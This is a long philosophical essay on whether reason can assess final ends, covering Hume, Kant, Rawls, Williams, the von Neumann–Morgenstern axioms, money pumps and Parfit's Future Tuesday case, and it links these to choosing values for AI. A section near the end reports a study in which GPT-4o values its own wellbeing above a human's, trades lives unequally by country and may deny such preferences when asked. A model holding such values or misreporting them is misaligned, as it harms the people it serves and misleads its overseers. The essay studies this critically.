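# Whether ends can be rational, and whose values an AI should serve

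## The question and the distinctions it rests on

Practical reason is the capacity people use to work out what to do. Most of that work is about means, such as which train to catch, which treatment to accept, or how to pay for a house. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reasoning can also assess ends, or whether people simply have ends and reason only about how to achieve them. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) frames this as a disagreement about whether the norms that bind people as they deliberate help them to criticise their ends or cover only the choice of means. The question arises for one person deciding how to live and for a society whose members want different things.

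In an example adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls, a woman lives to count blades of grass. Her job leaves the daylight hours free, she has moved to a town with large parks, and she exercises because kneeling is hard on the knees. She knows that nobody will ever use her totals. She has no false beliefs about grass, she is not hiding from grief, and when she thinks her life over, she finds nothing she would rather do. Her aims fit together better than most people's, but counting grass hardly seems worth a life. What, if anything, has she got wrong?

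One reply is that the grass-counter is living badly. The *Review of Badhwar Well being* (2016), which discusses a book by the philosopher Neera Badhwar, points out that anyone who denies that she has a life high in well-being must refer at some point to objective values. Even if she is living badly, it doesn't follow that she has made a mistake of reason. That depends on what sort of end she has and what sort of standard she has failed to meet.

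### Kinds of end

An end is anything that a person or group pursues. Suppose an amateur pianist is learning a sonata. Catching the bus to her teacher's house is an instrumental end, because she pursues it only for what it helps to bring about. Playing the opening bars is a constitutive end, because it is part of playing the sonata rather than a cause of it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives nearly the same example and counts both kinds as means, along with steps that meet a precondition or prevent an obstacle.) If she plays the sonata for its own sake, and would play it with nobody listening, then playing it is a final end.

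Suppose also that she has arranged much of her life around music: her friends are the people she plays with, and she took a dull job because it leaves her evenings free. Music then belongs to her comprehensive ends, the organised whole of what she lives for, which determines where her lesser aims fit and why they matter. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes such a whole as a plan of life, a hierarchy with the more general and permanent aims at the top and details, such as what to have for dinner, that the person fills in when the time comes. He notes that changes lower down do not usually affect the whole plan, but changes at the top do. If the pianist stopped caring about music, the lessons, the bus and the dull job would all lose their point, so a mistake about comprehensive ends, if such mistakes are possible, would be the most serious kind.

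### Two distinctions that cross

A person is structurally rational when her attitudes cohere with one another, whatever their content. She is substantively rational when she has attitudes, including ends, that there is good reason to have. Coherence can be local or global. A man who wants health more than anything, but intends out of habit to smoke, is locally coherent when he reaches for his lighter, because the lighter serves the smoking. He is globally incoherent, because smoking conflicts with what he wants most. The grass-counter is coherent both locally and globally, yet her end seems unreasonable. An end is reasonable in this sense if it can withstand an assessment of its content as well as of its fit with the person's other ends.

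The other distinction concerns where the standard for judging an end comes from. An internal standard uses only what the agent already believes, wants and values, or could reach from there by reflection. An external standard applies to her whether or not anything in her outlook supports it. Some external standards are very ambitious. Realists, as Wallace and Kiesewetter describe them, think that facts about what people have reason to do are prior to anybody's deliberation. Badhwar's own proposal is more modest, since she ties objective values to human needs, interests, reason and emotions, which makes them external to any one person but not to human beings in general.

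The two distinctions are separate, because criticism for incoherence can come from the inside or the outside, and so can criticism of content.

Structural criticism made from within a person's own attitudes is the easiest to accept. The philosopher John Broome imagines a man who knows his hotel is on fire and his only escape is through an open window. The man intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the fire kills him. A critic needs only the man's own end and belief to fault him.

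Someone might have an end, believe that a certain step is necessary for it, and refuse the step because he doesn't accept that having ends commits him to anything. Urging him to adopt the further end of being instrumentally rational won't help, because he won't take the means to that end either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops this case from a puzzle by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise grants the premises of a valid argument but declines to draw the conclusion. An observer who calls this man irrational is still criticising the structure of his attitudes, but by a standard he rejects. The standard is therefore external to him, unless nobody can have an end without accepting it.

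Criticism of content can draw entirely on the agent's own materials. A scholar who has pursued reputation for its own sake thinks about the colleagues she most admires, notices that she admires them partly for not caring about reputation, and concludes that it isn't worth living for. Her earlier attitudes did not contradict one another: one can want fame and admire people who don't. Her verdict is about whether the end is worth having. (A sceptic will say that she has merely found a hidden conflict among her attitudes, and this is one of the places where philosophers disagree about how much reflection can do.)

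That leaves judging an end's content by an external standard. The usual example is a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows which button to press. His intention to press it coheres with everything else he wants. If what people ought to do depends only on their strongest desires, he ought to press it. Someone who thinks he ought not to needs a source of reasons other than his desires, and probably needs the same source to criticise the grass-counter.

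Some cases are hard to classify. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Sharon Street's suggestion that the example has two readings. If the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets booking an agonising operation for that day, his earlier and later selves conflict and the problem looks structural. If his preferences don't change, and he doesn't mind the agony even while it lasts, incoherence is much harder to find.

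### Hume's argument

The classic case for thinking that the grass-counter has made no mistake comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The argument appears in Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will* and again in Hume's *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood.
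2. Truth is agreement, and falsehood disagreement, with real relations of ideas (as in mathematics) or with matters of fact. So only something that represents can be true or false.
3. A passion, which for Hume covers desires and aversions as well as emotions, represents nothing. An angry man has his anger as he has his thirst or his height.
4. So no passion is true or false, and none can be contrary to reason or in conformity with it.

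Hume allows that people call a passion unreasonable in two looser senses, when someone fears or hopes for a thing that doesn't exist, or when she chooses means that won't work because she is wrong about causes and effects. Even then, he says, it is strictly the judgement that is unreasonable and not the passion. If I long for a fruit because I think it delicious, the longing stops when you convince me that it isn't. Where no false belief is involved, reason can neither justify nor condemn the passion. Hume accepts that it is therefore not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He suggests that people think they feel reason restraining their desires because they mistake calm passions, such as benevolence or the love of life, for reason.

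Hume also argues from motivation. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and the sum alone would not move him. Hume infers that since reason alone never produces an action, it cannot oppose a passion either. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, replies that doubts about whether pure practical reason can motivate presuppose that it has no content that could guide action. If it does have such content, the argument does not show that rational people are unable to act on it.

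A modern version of the third step relies on a difference between beliefs and intentions. A belief should change when the world turns out otherwise, whereas an intention to go shopping on Wednesday doesn't lapse because one hasn't shopped yet; the person tries to change the world to match. That difference is real, but it doesn't by itself show that intentions and desires aren't subject to any standard. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, grants that Hume's arguments are valid but objects that their premises beg the question. Why should anyone who takes practical reasoning seriously agree that reason deals only with truth and falsehood? And why couldn't a state of mind both respond to the world and guide action, as emotions seem to? For example, fear of something one knows to be harmless seems irrational, even though it doesn't rest on a false belief.

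Millgram's explanation is that Hume thought of mental contents as very like pictures, which get their meaning by resembling what they derive from. Someone who gives up that theory of mind has much less reason to grant that passions represent nothing.

### Was Hume a Humean?

Philosophers now use the name "Humean view" for the claim that reason can assess means and beliefs but not final ends. It is doubtful whether Hume held this view. Millgram reads Hume as concluding, in both arguments, that practical reasoning does not exist at all, even about means. Suppose I want a persimmon for its taste and then realise that it is unripe. Usually the desire fades, but if it doesn't, I have made no mistake on this reading of Hume. I also make no mistake if I want the persimmon, know that it is on top of the refrigerator and feel no inclination to fetch it. An instrumentalist, who thinks that reasoning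 from ends to means binds us, has to call my lack of inclination irrational.

The text gives this reading some support. Hume says that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's own acknowledged lesser good to one's greater, or to choose one's total ruin to spare a stranger a slight unease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who thinks people ought to do what best satisfies their strongest desires would condemn the choice of ruin whenever it runs against those desires. But philosophers dispute the interpretation. Dorsey rejects both the "nihilist" reading, on which Hume admits no reasons for action, and the more popular one that ties a person's reasons to her desires. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, says that Hume seems to have had no theory of practical rationality, and Mason observes that philosophers call several quite distinct views "Humean".

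The singing man in the burning hotel has no false belief, so by Hume's premises he isn't irrational. Most Humeans want to say he is, but then they accept at least one norm that applies to intentions and not just to beliefs. They can't use Hume's argument to explain why such norms should apply to means but not to ends.

### Kant, Rawls and Weber

Immanuel Kant held that rationality requires more than taking the means to one's ends. In the *Groundwork* (1785) he separates hypothetical imperatives, which command an action as a means to something a person wills, from categorical imperatives, which command it without reference to any other end. "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test" no longer applies to someone who gives up on law, but "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance" applies even to someone who has no interest in the drowning man. Kant also compares a doctor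 with a poisoner. Each is irrational in the same way if he wills his end and refuses the means he believes necessary, so the hypothetical imperative doesn't distinguish them, and condemning the poisoning requires a categorical one. Later Kantians try to derive such a requirement from what is involved in being an agent at all. If they succeed, even the poisoner could discover it by reflecting on his own agency.

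Rawls uses "rational" and "reasonable" as technical terms for different things. The rational concerns how a person pursues her own good. By his simple principles, she takes the most effective means, prefers a plan that achieves everything another would and more, and prefers the plan more likely to succeed. For example, a traveller who can do in Paris everything she wants to do in Rome, and more, should go to Paris. These principles often fail to decide between whole lives. Among the plans they allow, the rational plan is the one she would choose after careful reflection with all the relevant facts, and she judges for herself what she most wants.

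So if the grass-counter would still choose grass after such reflection, her plan is rational. Rawls thinks that people generally enjoy using more complex abilities and so prefer plans that develop wider interests, but this is a claim about human psychology and gives her no reason to change if she is an exception. His best-known use of the rational is in the original position, a thought experiment about justice in which the parties choose principles for their society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, their task is to pick the principles that best enable them to pursue their final ends and fundamental interests.

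Rawls's idea of the reasonable, which he sets out most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993), concerns how people deal with one another. Reasonable people propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do, and they accept that others can reason conscientiously and still reach different views about how to live. An employer who owns the only factory in town and uses that to impose brutal terms may be rational but unreasonable. The grass-counter is reasonable in Rawls's sense if she pays her taxes and stays off private lawns. The question about her, however, is whether her end can withstand scrutiny of its content, and Rawls's term is too narrow to cover that.

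The sociologist Max Weber called an action "value-rational" when a person does it because they consciously believe it is valuable for its own sake, whether or not it is likely to succeed. He was classifying actions by what motivates them, so a value-rational act can rest on a belief that nobody could defend.

The question arises for artificial intelligence because someone, whether a user, a company or a legislature, has to choose the values a system is built to pursue. A machine that counted grass with perfect efficiency would be as coherent as the woman in the park, so its makers could not tell from its coherence whether they had given it the right ends. Value alignment means making an AI system act on an intended set of values, and it includes choosing those values. The candidates include a person's instructions and her interests, two of the options listed by the philosopher Iason Gabriel.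 If final ends cannot be assessed by reason, the people choosing can find out what others want and check that those wants are coherent, but they cannot claim that the result is more rational than a coherent rival. If final ends can be assessed by reason, they need a standard for doing so, and they owe an explanation of that standard to the people who don't share it.

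## What consistency rules out and what it leaves open

Decision theorists make the demand for consistency exact by stating a few conditions, or axioms, on how a person's preferences must fit together. They then work out how someone who meets all of them would choose. If the grass-counter broke one of the axioms, her critics would have a complaint that she couldn't dismiss as a difference of taste.

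### Four axioms and a theorem

The axioms are about prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of a dry afternoon in the park and a 30% chance of rain. A guaranteed outcome is a prospect in which that outcome has probability 1. $X \succ Y$ means that a person prefers X to Y, $X \sim Y$ that she is indifferent between them, and $X \succeq Y$ that one or the other holds. $pX + (1-p)Z$ is a gamble that yields X with probability $p$ and Z otherwise.

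- Completeness: for any X and Y, $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$. She can rank any two prospects, if only by being indifferent.
- Transitivity: if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.
- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$. Nothing is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering.
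- Independence: for any Z and any $p$ above 0 and up to 1, $X \succeq Y$ if and only if $pX + (1-p)Z \succeq pY + (1-p)Z$. Mixing the same third prospect into both sides leaves her preference as it was.

Completeness is more demanding than it looks because it doesn't allow gaps in preferences. A student might be unable to rank a career in music against one in medicine, and still be unable to rank them after a small bonus is added to the medical salary. She has a gap in her preferences, because the bonus would have made her prefer medicine if she had been indifferent.

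Continuity sounds wrong when the worst outcome is terrible, because it requires someone who prefers two pounds to one pound, and one pound to death, to accept some tiny risk of death for the extra pound. But people do cross busy roads to save a pound. Independence is easier to accept. If the grass-counter prefers the meadow to the lawn, and will stay at home if a coin lands tails, she should prefer going to the meadow on heads to going to the lawn on heads.

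John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person's preferences meet these four axioms exactly when there is a function $u$, which gives each outcome $o$ a number, such that

$$X \succeq Y \iff \sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

where $P_X(o)$ is the probability of $o$ in prospect X. The sums are expected utilities. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, as with scales of temperature: if $u$ fits her preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$.

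Suppose the grass-counter ranks a full day's counting first, half a day second and a day of rain last. We can give the full day a utility of 1 and the rain 0. If she is indifferent between a certain half-day and a gamble with a 60% chance of the full day and a 40% chance of rain, then the half-day has a utility of 0.6. This commits her to other preferences that nobody has asked her about. For instance, she has to prefer the half-day to a fair coin toss between the full day and the rain, because the toss has an expected utility of only 0.5.

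Mamou (2018) writes in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that a person who meets the axioms acts as if she were maximising expected utility. These utilities summarise her preferences but don't explain them, and the theorem does not show that anyone has a utility function in her head.

More importantly for the grass-counter, the theorem doesn't limit which outcomes get high numbers. Whatever numbers we assign to a list of outcomes, someone who always prefers the prospect with the higher expected number meets all four axioms. Her preferences are complete and transitive because any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive. They satisfy continuity and independence because an expected value is a weighted average of the utilities. So an agent can have any ranking of outcomes, however odd, and still be consistent. For example,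 Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger could assign a utility of −1 to the destruction and −2 to the scratch.

### Money pumps

The theorem also gives nobody a reason to meet the axioms. The usual reason offered is the money-pump argument, which says that people who don't meet them can end up worse off by their own standards. Gustafsson (2022) defends this argument at length in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He thinks it works for completeness, transitivity and independence, and that almost the same kind of argument can be given for continuity.

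One of his examples shows how a sensible person might have circular preferences. She can have coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar (A, B and C). She can't taste a difference of one lump, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she can taste a difference of two lumps, and since she has a sweet tooth, she prefers C to A.

Suppose that she will pay 1 to swap any cup for one she prefers. She starts with A. A seller offers her C in exchange for A and a fee of 1, and she accepts. He then offers B for C and another 1, and finally A for B and another 1, and she accepts both times. She is back with the cup she started with and has lost 3, and the seller can begin again. (A committee can have circular preferences too, if it decides by majority vote, even when each of its members is consistent.)

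The main objection is that she loses only because she is short-sighted. If she knows that all three offers are coming, she can reason backwards from the last. By then she would hold B, and she would pay to swap it for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and 3 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with C and 1 poorer. She prefers C to A even at equal cost, so she would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between C for a fee of 1 and A for nothing, and she takes C. The money pump fails because she pays only once, for something she prefers.

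Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version, and builds another that works on people who have it. The woman again holds A. The seller first asks for a fee of 1 to go away. If she declines, he will offer to swap A for B and then go away. If she declines that too, he will offer to swap A for C. She can see that she would accept the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. At the start, then, she is choosing between A with a fee and B without one, and she pays the fee. She could have kept A for free by declining all three offers, but she knows she wouldn't decline them all.

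The order of the offers matters. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) note in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that a standard objection to reasoning backwards is that it assumes people would go on trusting their own rationality even after making choices that only an irrational person would make. When the fee comes at the start, each choice that the reasoning recommends ends the dealings, so Gustafsson doesn't need that assumption.

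A determined person might avoid the money pump by deciding at the outset to refuse every offer and keeping to that plan. Gustafsson rejects this solution, but his argument assumes that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still be reached from there. Someone who thinks that having made a plan is a reason to keep to it won't accept that assumption, so the money pump is a strong argument for transitivity but not a proof.

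Even if it were a proof, it would show only that the coffee drinker must give up one of her three preferences. She can break the circle by reversing any of them, and her losses don't determine which one she should reverse. The same holds for means and ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) adapts a case from Stephen Darwall in which Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as possible, believes that this requires a cleaver, and doesn't intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, but it doesn't follow that she has any reason to fetch the cleaver, because she could become just as coherent by giving up the killing.

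### Broome's traveller

The coffee drinker can also escape by saying that paying for A when she could have kept it for nothing is a different outcome from simply paying for A, and one she ranks below B. Gustafsson blocks this move with the rule that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. But the rule presupposes that rationality sometimes requires indifference, and a Humean is supposed to deny that rationality requires anything of a single preference.

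Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, turned this into a general argument. He distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think that no preference or combination of preferences can be irrational, from moderate Humeans, who think that some combinations can be, though no single preference can. Anyone who accepts the axioms and no other standard for ends is a moderate. Broome claims that no moderate position is stable.

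His example is a traveller called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a circle, $H \succ R \succ M \succ H$. Maurice replies that his critics have described his options too coarsely, because staying at home makes him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore counts these as two different options, $H_m$ and $H_r$, and says his real ranking is $H_r \succ R \succ M \succ H_m$, which isn't circular.

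Anyone can use this device. Transitivity applies only when the same option appears in two comparisons, as Y does when X is preferred to Y and Y is preferred to Z. If a person may describe every option as "Y when the alternative was X" or "Y when the alternative was Z", then no option appears in two of the choices she faces, and her choices between pairs cannot violate transitivity. Transitivity still applies to comparisons such as $H_r$ against $H_m$, but nobody can face that choice, because it would require staying at home with two different alternatives at once.

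Some redescriptions are plainly fair. Mamou repeats an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest picks from two desserts and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but she takes the small apple over the big one out of politeness. Nobody would call her irrational, because taking the bigger of two apples is rude and taking the only apple isn't. Other redescriptions look like excuses. In a well-known experiment, people choose between health programmes for a disease expected to kill 600. Most prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone, but when the same programmes are described by deaths, so that the certain option is that 400 will die, most prefer the gamble. These people are inconsistent only if "200 are saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome, and a subject who insisted they were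 different to him would be as consistent as Sen's guest.

Broome offers two possible rules to stop the excuses. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any distinction, but to require indifference where the difference doesn't justify a preference. Both rules require someone to judge which differences it is reasonable to care about, which is a judgement about the content of preferences. Humeans can't make that judgement without giving up their view, but if they don't make it, they have to allow any pattern of choices.

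James Dreier, whose reply Mamou reports, thinks the moderate can defend the position by asking Maurice whether he cares how staying at home compares with the particular alternative. If he does, his preferences are fine, but they are irrational if he doesn't care or hadn't noticed the circle. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would rank $H_r$ above mountaineering if he could imagine the choice. Mamou finds the test unreliable. He invents Mauricette, who has the same circle of preferences and stays at home rather than go to Rome because she would be homesick there knowing that she could have stayed. Her choices seem just as defensible, but she might well rank mountaineering above any kind of staying at home.

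Mamou's own answer is that decision theory begins only after someone has described the options, and that it assumes the description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice is inconsistent under the coarse description but not the fine one, and he can't claim that both are complete. Mamou thinks that a separate theory of how to represent choices has to settle which one is correct, and that Broome is therefore asking decision theory to answer a question outside its scope. Mamou admits that an objection to Humeanism might still succeed at the earlier stage, when the options are described.

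I think the moderate Humean position survives in Dreier's form, but it lets the Humean criticise less than she hoped. She can criticise Maurice if he invents the fear of cowardice to get out of an argument, but not if the fear is real, however silly it is. If he sincerely minded whether his train left on an odd or an even minute, she would have to allow for that too. Her criticisms depend on facts about what he cares about, and she can't use consistency to show that some of those cares are unreasonable.

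### Consistent people with strange ends

Philosophers have invented several characters to test whether that result is tolerable. Rawls invented the grass-counter. Allan Gibbard added a coherent anorexic, who would rather starve to death than have a figure plump enough to sustain life, and a coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. Each is fully informed and has thought the matter through. Parfit's man with Future Tuesday Indifference is another such character.

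All four can meet the axioms. Caligula's utilities rise with the amount of suffering he causes, and the grass-counter's with the number of blades she counts. Parfit's man can assign each pain a utility of minus its intensity, or 0 if it falls on a Tuesday. He then prefers agony on Tuesday to a headache on Wednesday, but his preferences among gambles over pains and days are consistent, and no seller can drain his money through a series of trades he accepts. He can be exploited only if his preferences change at midnight, because he would then pay on Monday to move an operation to Tuesday and pay again on Tuesday to move it to another day.

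The four cases may not all seem wrong in the same way. Most people would say at most that Caligula is evil and should be stopped, and a Humean can say that without calling him irrational. The anorexic is harder, because in real cases people often suspect a distorted belief about the body or a wish to recover that the illness overrides, and Gibbard's description excludes both. The man who ignores Tuesdays is the best case for the critic of Humeanism. He harms nobody else, so morality isn't the issue, and he disregards his own agony, which hardly anyone considers a matter of taste.

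Parfit used agony of this kind against subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons all come from what she wants or cares about. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, describes the general argument. Applied to the Tuesday man, it runs as follows:

1. If subjectivism is true, a man has a reason to do something now only if it serves something he wants now.
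2. A man could be informed and consistent and yet want nothing now that avoiding agony next Tuesday would serve.
3. So if subjectivism is true, such a man has no reason now to avoid that agony.
4. But everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
5. So subjectivism is false.

If Parfit is right, the man who knows what is coming and does not care is ignoring a reason to care, and his indifference is a substantive mistake that no test of coherence would detect.

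David Sobel is a subjectivist who accepts the fourth premise and rejects the first. He thinks that a reason someone will have later gives her a reason now to prepare for it, much as a reason to pursue an end gives her a reason to take the means. Sobel defines agony as a state that one dislikes while in it, so anyone who is going to be in agony will have a reason to avoid it then and therefore has one now. This gives the man who will regret the operation when Tuesday comes a reason to avoid it. It gives no such reason to a man who wouldn't mind even on the day, since by Sobel's definition he wouldn't be in agony. Shemmer also points out an awkward consequence of Sobel's view: someone who foresaw that she would lose her intellectual interests and live for money would have to start working towards a fortune now, even if she saw no attraction in such a life.

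Sharon Street, who holds that reasons depend on an agent's own evaluative standpoint, rejects the fourth premise. On her view, future agony gives nearly everyone a current reason, but only because nearly everyone cares about it. She defends the Tuesday man by imagining him in detail. Suppose that a peculiar evolutionary history has produced a creature, Indy, who becomes detached from his pain at regular intervals that happen to coincide with Tuesdays. He feels the pain but remains calm, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals. When he books his operation for a Tuesday, he is choosing a day when he won't suffer from it, and he no longer seems irrational.

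Richard Chappell replied in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that Indy differs from the man in Parfit's example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding his pain. His indifference follows a change in how pain affects him, so he may be responding to that change rather than to the day. Parfit's man has the same psychology all week and cares about Tuesday as such. To tell the two apart, Chappell offers a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday, produced by a machine that also makes the victim believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If Indy picks the Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays and never had Future Tuesday Indifference, but if he picks the Tuesday, he no longer looks sane.

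I think Chappell is right that Street's description changes the case, and that Indy seems reasonable because she makes him calm. This removes a defence of the Tuesday man but doesn't show what is wrong with him. Chappell concludes that the real indifference seems irrational "intuitively", and Parfit's fourth premise has no other support either. Street also relies on intuition when she expects readers to stop finding Indy irrational once they picture him properly. People's intuitions also vary more than Parfit assumed. Shemmer observes that people smoke, skip health insurance and walk along cliff edges, and that others don't always think them irrational for giving their future pain little or no weight. Agony is an extreme case, but Shemmer doesn't think it is special in other ways.

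Parfit needs the judgement that the day of the week is no reason to care less about a pain. Broome needed a judgement of the same kind to stop Maurice, and his rule about differences would directly rule out the Tuesday man's attitude. Nearly everyone would accept the judgement about Tuesdays. Anyone who wants to assess ends has more trouble with the grass-counter, because criticising her requires a much more contentious judgement, and consistency helps no more with her case than with the Tuesday man's.

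### Consistent choices in language models

Until recently, all the consistent agents with objectionable ends were imaginary. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for real ones among large language models, AI systems that produce text in reply to a prompt. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

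They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome $x$ gets a mean utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$. The larger the gap between two means, compared with the noise, the more often the model should pick the outcome with the higher one:

$$\Pr(\text{model picks } x \text{ rather than } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns the gap into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick $x$ about 84% of the time. A good fit to choices the researchers held back indicates that the model's answers come close to a single ranking.

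The fit improved steadily as models got larger. In the largest models, preferences formed a circle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce circles in 25% of triples. Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the expected utilities of the gambles' outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

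Some of the values were ones that few people would defend. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries, fitted a curve $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$ for each country X, and used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. By this measure GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny that it prefers one country's people to another's when asked directly.

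Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's values. They had a language model simulate a citizens' assembly with profiles from the US census, and trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the assembly's choices. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of open questions on which it chose its own highest-utility answer fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%. So the researchers could replace much of what the model preferred without much effect on how far its preferences guided its answers, which is roughly what one would expect if consistency and content are separate. (It also fits the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, but one small model is weak evidence for that.)

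How stable these preferences are is a separate question. Asking each question in both orders cancels out a habit of picking the first option but also hides it, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between everything. Because the models had to choose, the test can't reveal a gap like the music student's. Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a person who is indifferent between many things also satisfies the completeness axiom. A model that ranked the 500 sentences by how pleasant they sounded would also produce very few circular preferences. The results on gambles count somewhat against that explanation. So does another experiment, in which larger models valued intermediate states according to where they were likely to lead, though only when the probabilities were realistic.

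The exchange rates are less reliable than the overall ranking. If two countries' curves have the same slope $a$ and differ in height by $d$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{d/a}$. A gap of only 2.3 times the slope therefore gives a rate of ten to one, and a small error in measuring the heights produces a large error in the rate. I have a fair amount of trust in the finding that these models' forced choices come close to a single ranking, and much less in the claim that GPT-4o values a Japanese life at ten American ones.

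## Reasoning about one's own final ends

If consistency can't tell a person which ends to have, she needs something else to reason with, and the obvious candidate is whatever she already cares about. In *Internal and external reasons*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams (1979) argued that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motivations she already has. He called such reasons internal. An external reason would apply to her even if nothing in her motivations led to it.

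### What deliberation can reach

On Williams's view, wanting to do something doesn't always give a person a reason to do it. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes his bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. A person may also have reasons he doesn't know about, because he is unaware of some fact or of one of his own motivations.

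On Williams's account, a person deliberates from loyalties, long-term projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things, as well as ordinary desires, and many of these motivations may be unselfish. Deliberation includes finding means to an end, but also fitting two aims into the same week, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make an evening entertaining. Williams counts imagination too. Someone who longs to live in the country might lose the desire after picturing a wet February there in detail, and imagining something vividly can also create a new desire. Deliberation can therefore add or remove final ends.

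He takes his main example from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insist that there is a reason for him to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from his own motivations would lead him to enlist. Learning this wouldn't make the family withdraw their claim, so they must mean that he has an external reason. Williams argues that they can't be right:

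1. If there is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could in principle enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does intentionally. An external reason holds whatever his motivations are, so its holding can't by itself explain his enlisting.
3. The explanation would have to be that he came to believe in the reason. Such a belief may well motivate people, but Owen doesn't have it now, so in coming to believe he would acquire a new motivation.
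4. It isn't enough that he acquires the motivation somehow, since a stirring speech could give it to him. The defender of external reasons needs him to acquire it by considering the matter correctly, which Williams takes to mean by deliberating rationally.
5. Rational deliberation has to start from motivations that Owen already has. If it could lead from those to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along.
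6. So Owen has no external reason to enlist, and the same argument works against any other supposed external reason.

Many philosophers read Williams as relying on the premise that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) calls this version the classical argument and lists among its weaknesses that many philosophers reject this premise. But Williams doesn't seem to need it, because at step 3 he grants that a belief about reasons can motivate. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* also argues that the usual readings misunderstand him. Williams accepts that critics can call a person cruel, selfish or imprudent, but he rejects the further charge of irrationality. He thinks that charge is bluff once the critic has given up any claim about the person's own motivations.

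John McDowell attacked step 4 in *Might there be external reasons?* (1995). He agrees that someone who comes to see an external reason must end up considering the matter correctly, but denies that he must have got there by deliberating correctly. Cadilha (2019), in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, illustrates the view with a man who finds a wallet that a passer-by has dropped. If he had a bad upbringing, he may see no reason to give it back, and no argument from his existing motivations will persuade him. Getting him to see one might take something like a conversion. Afterwards he deliberates well and can see that there was a reason to return the wallet even when he did not recognize it.

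*The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* (Faulkner 2019) has a similar case from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An officer regularly lends army money to a merchant, Trifonov, who always repays it with interest and a present. When Trifonov hears that the officer is losing his command, he keeps the last 4,500 roubles and denies ever receiving any money. Suppose the officer had trusted him as a friend. Trifonov may fully understand what people mean by friendship, but if he starts by asking what serves his interests, he can't reason his way to the view that friendship rules out keeping the money.

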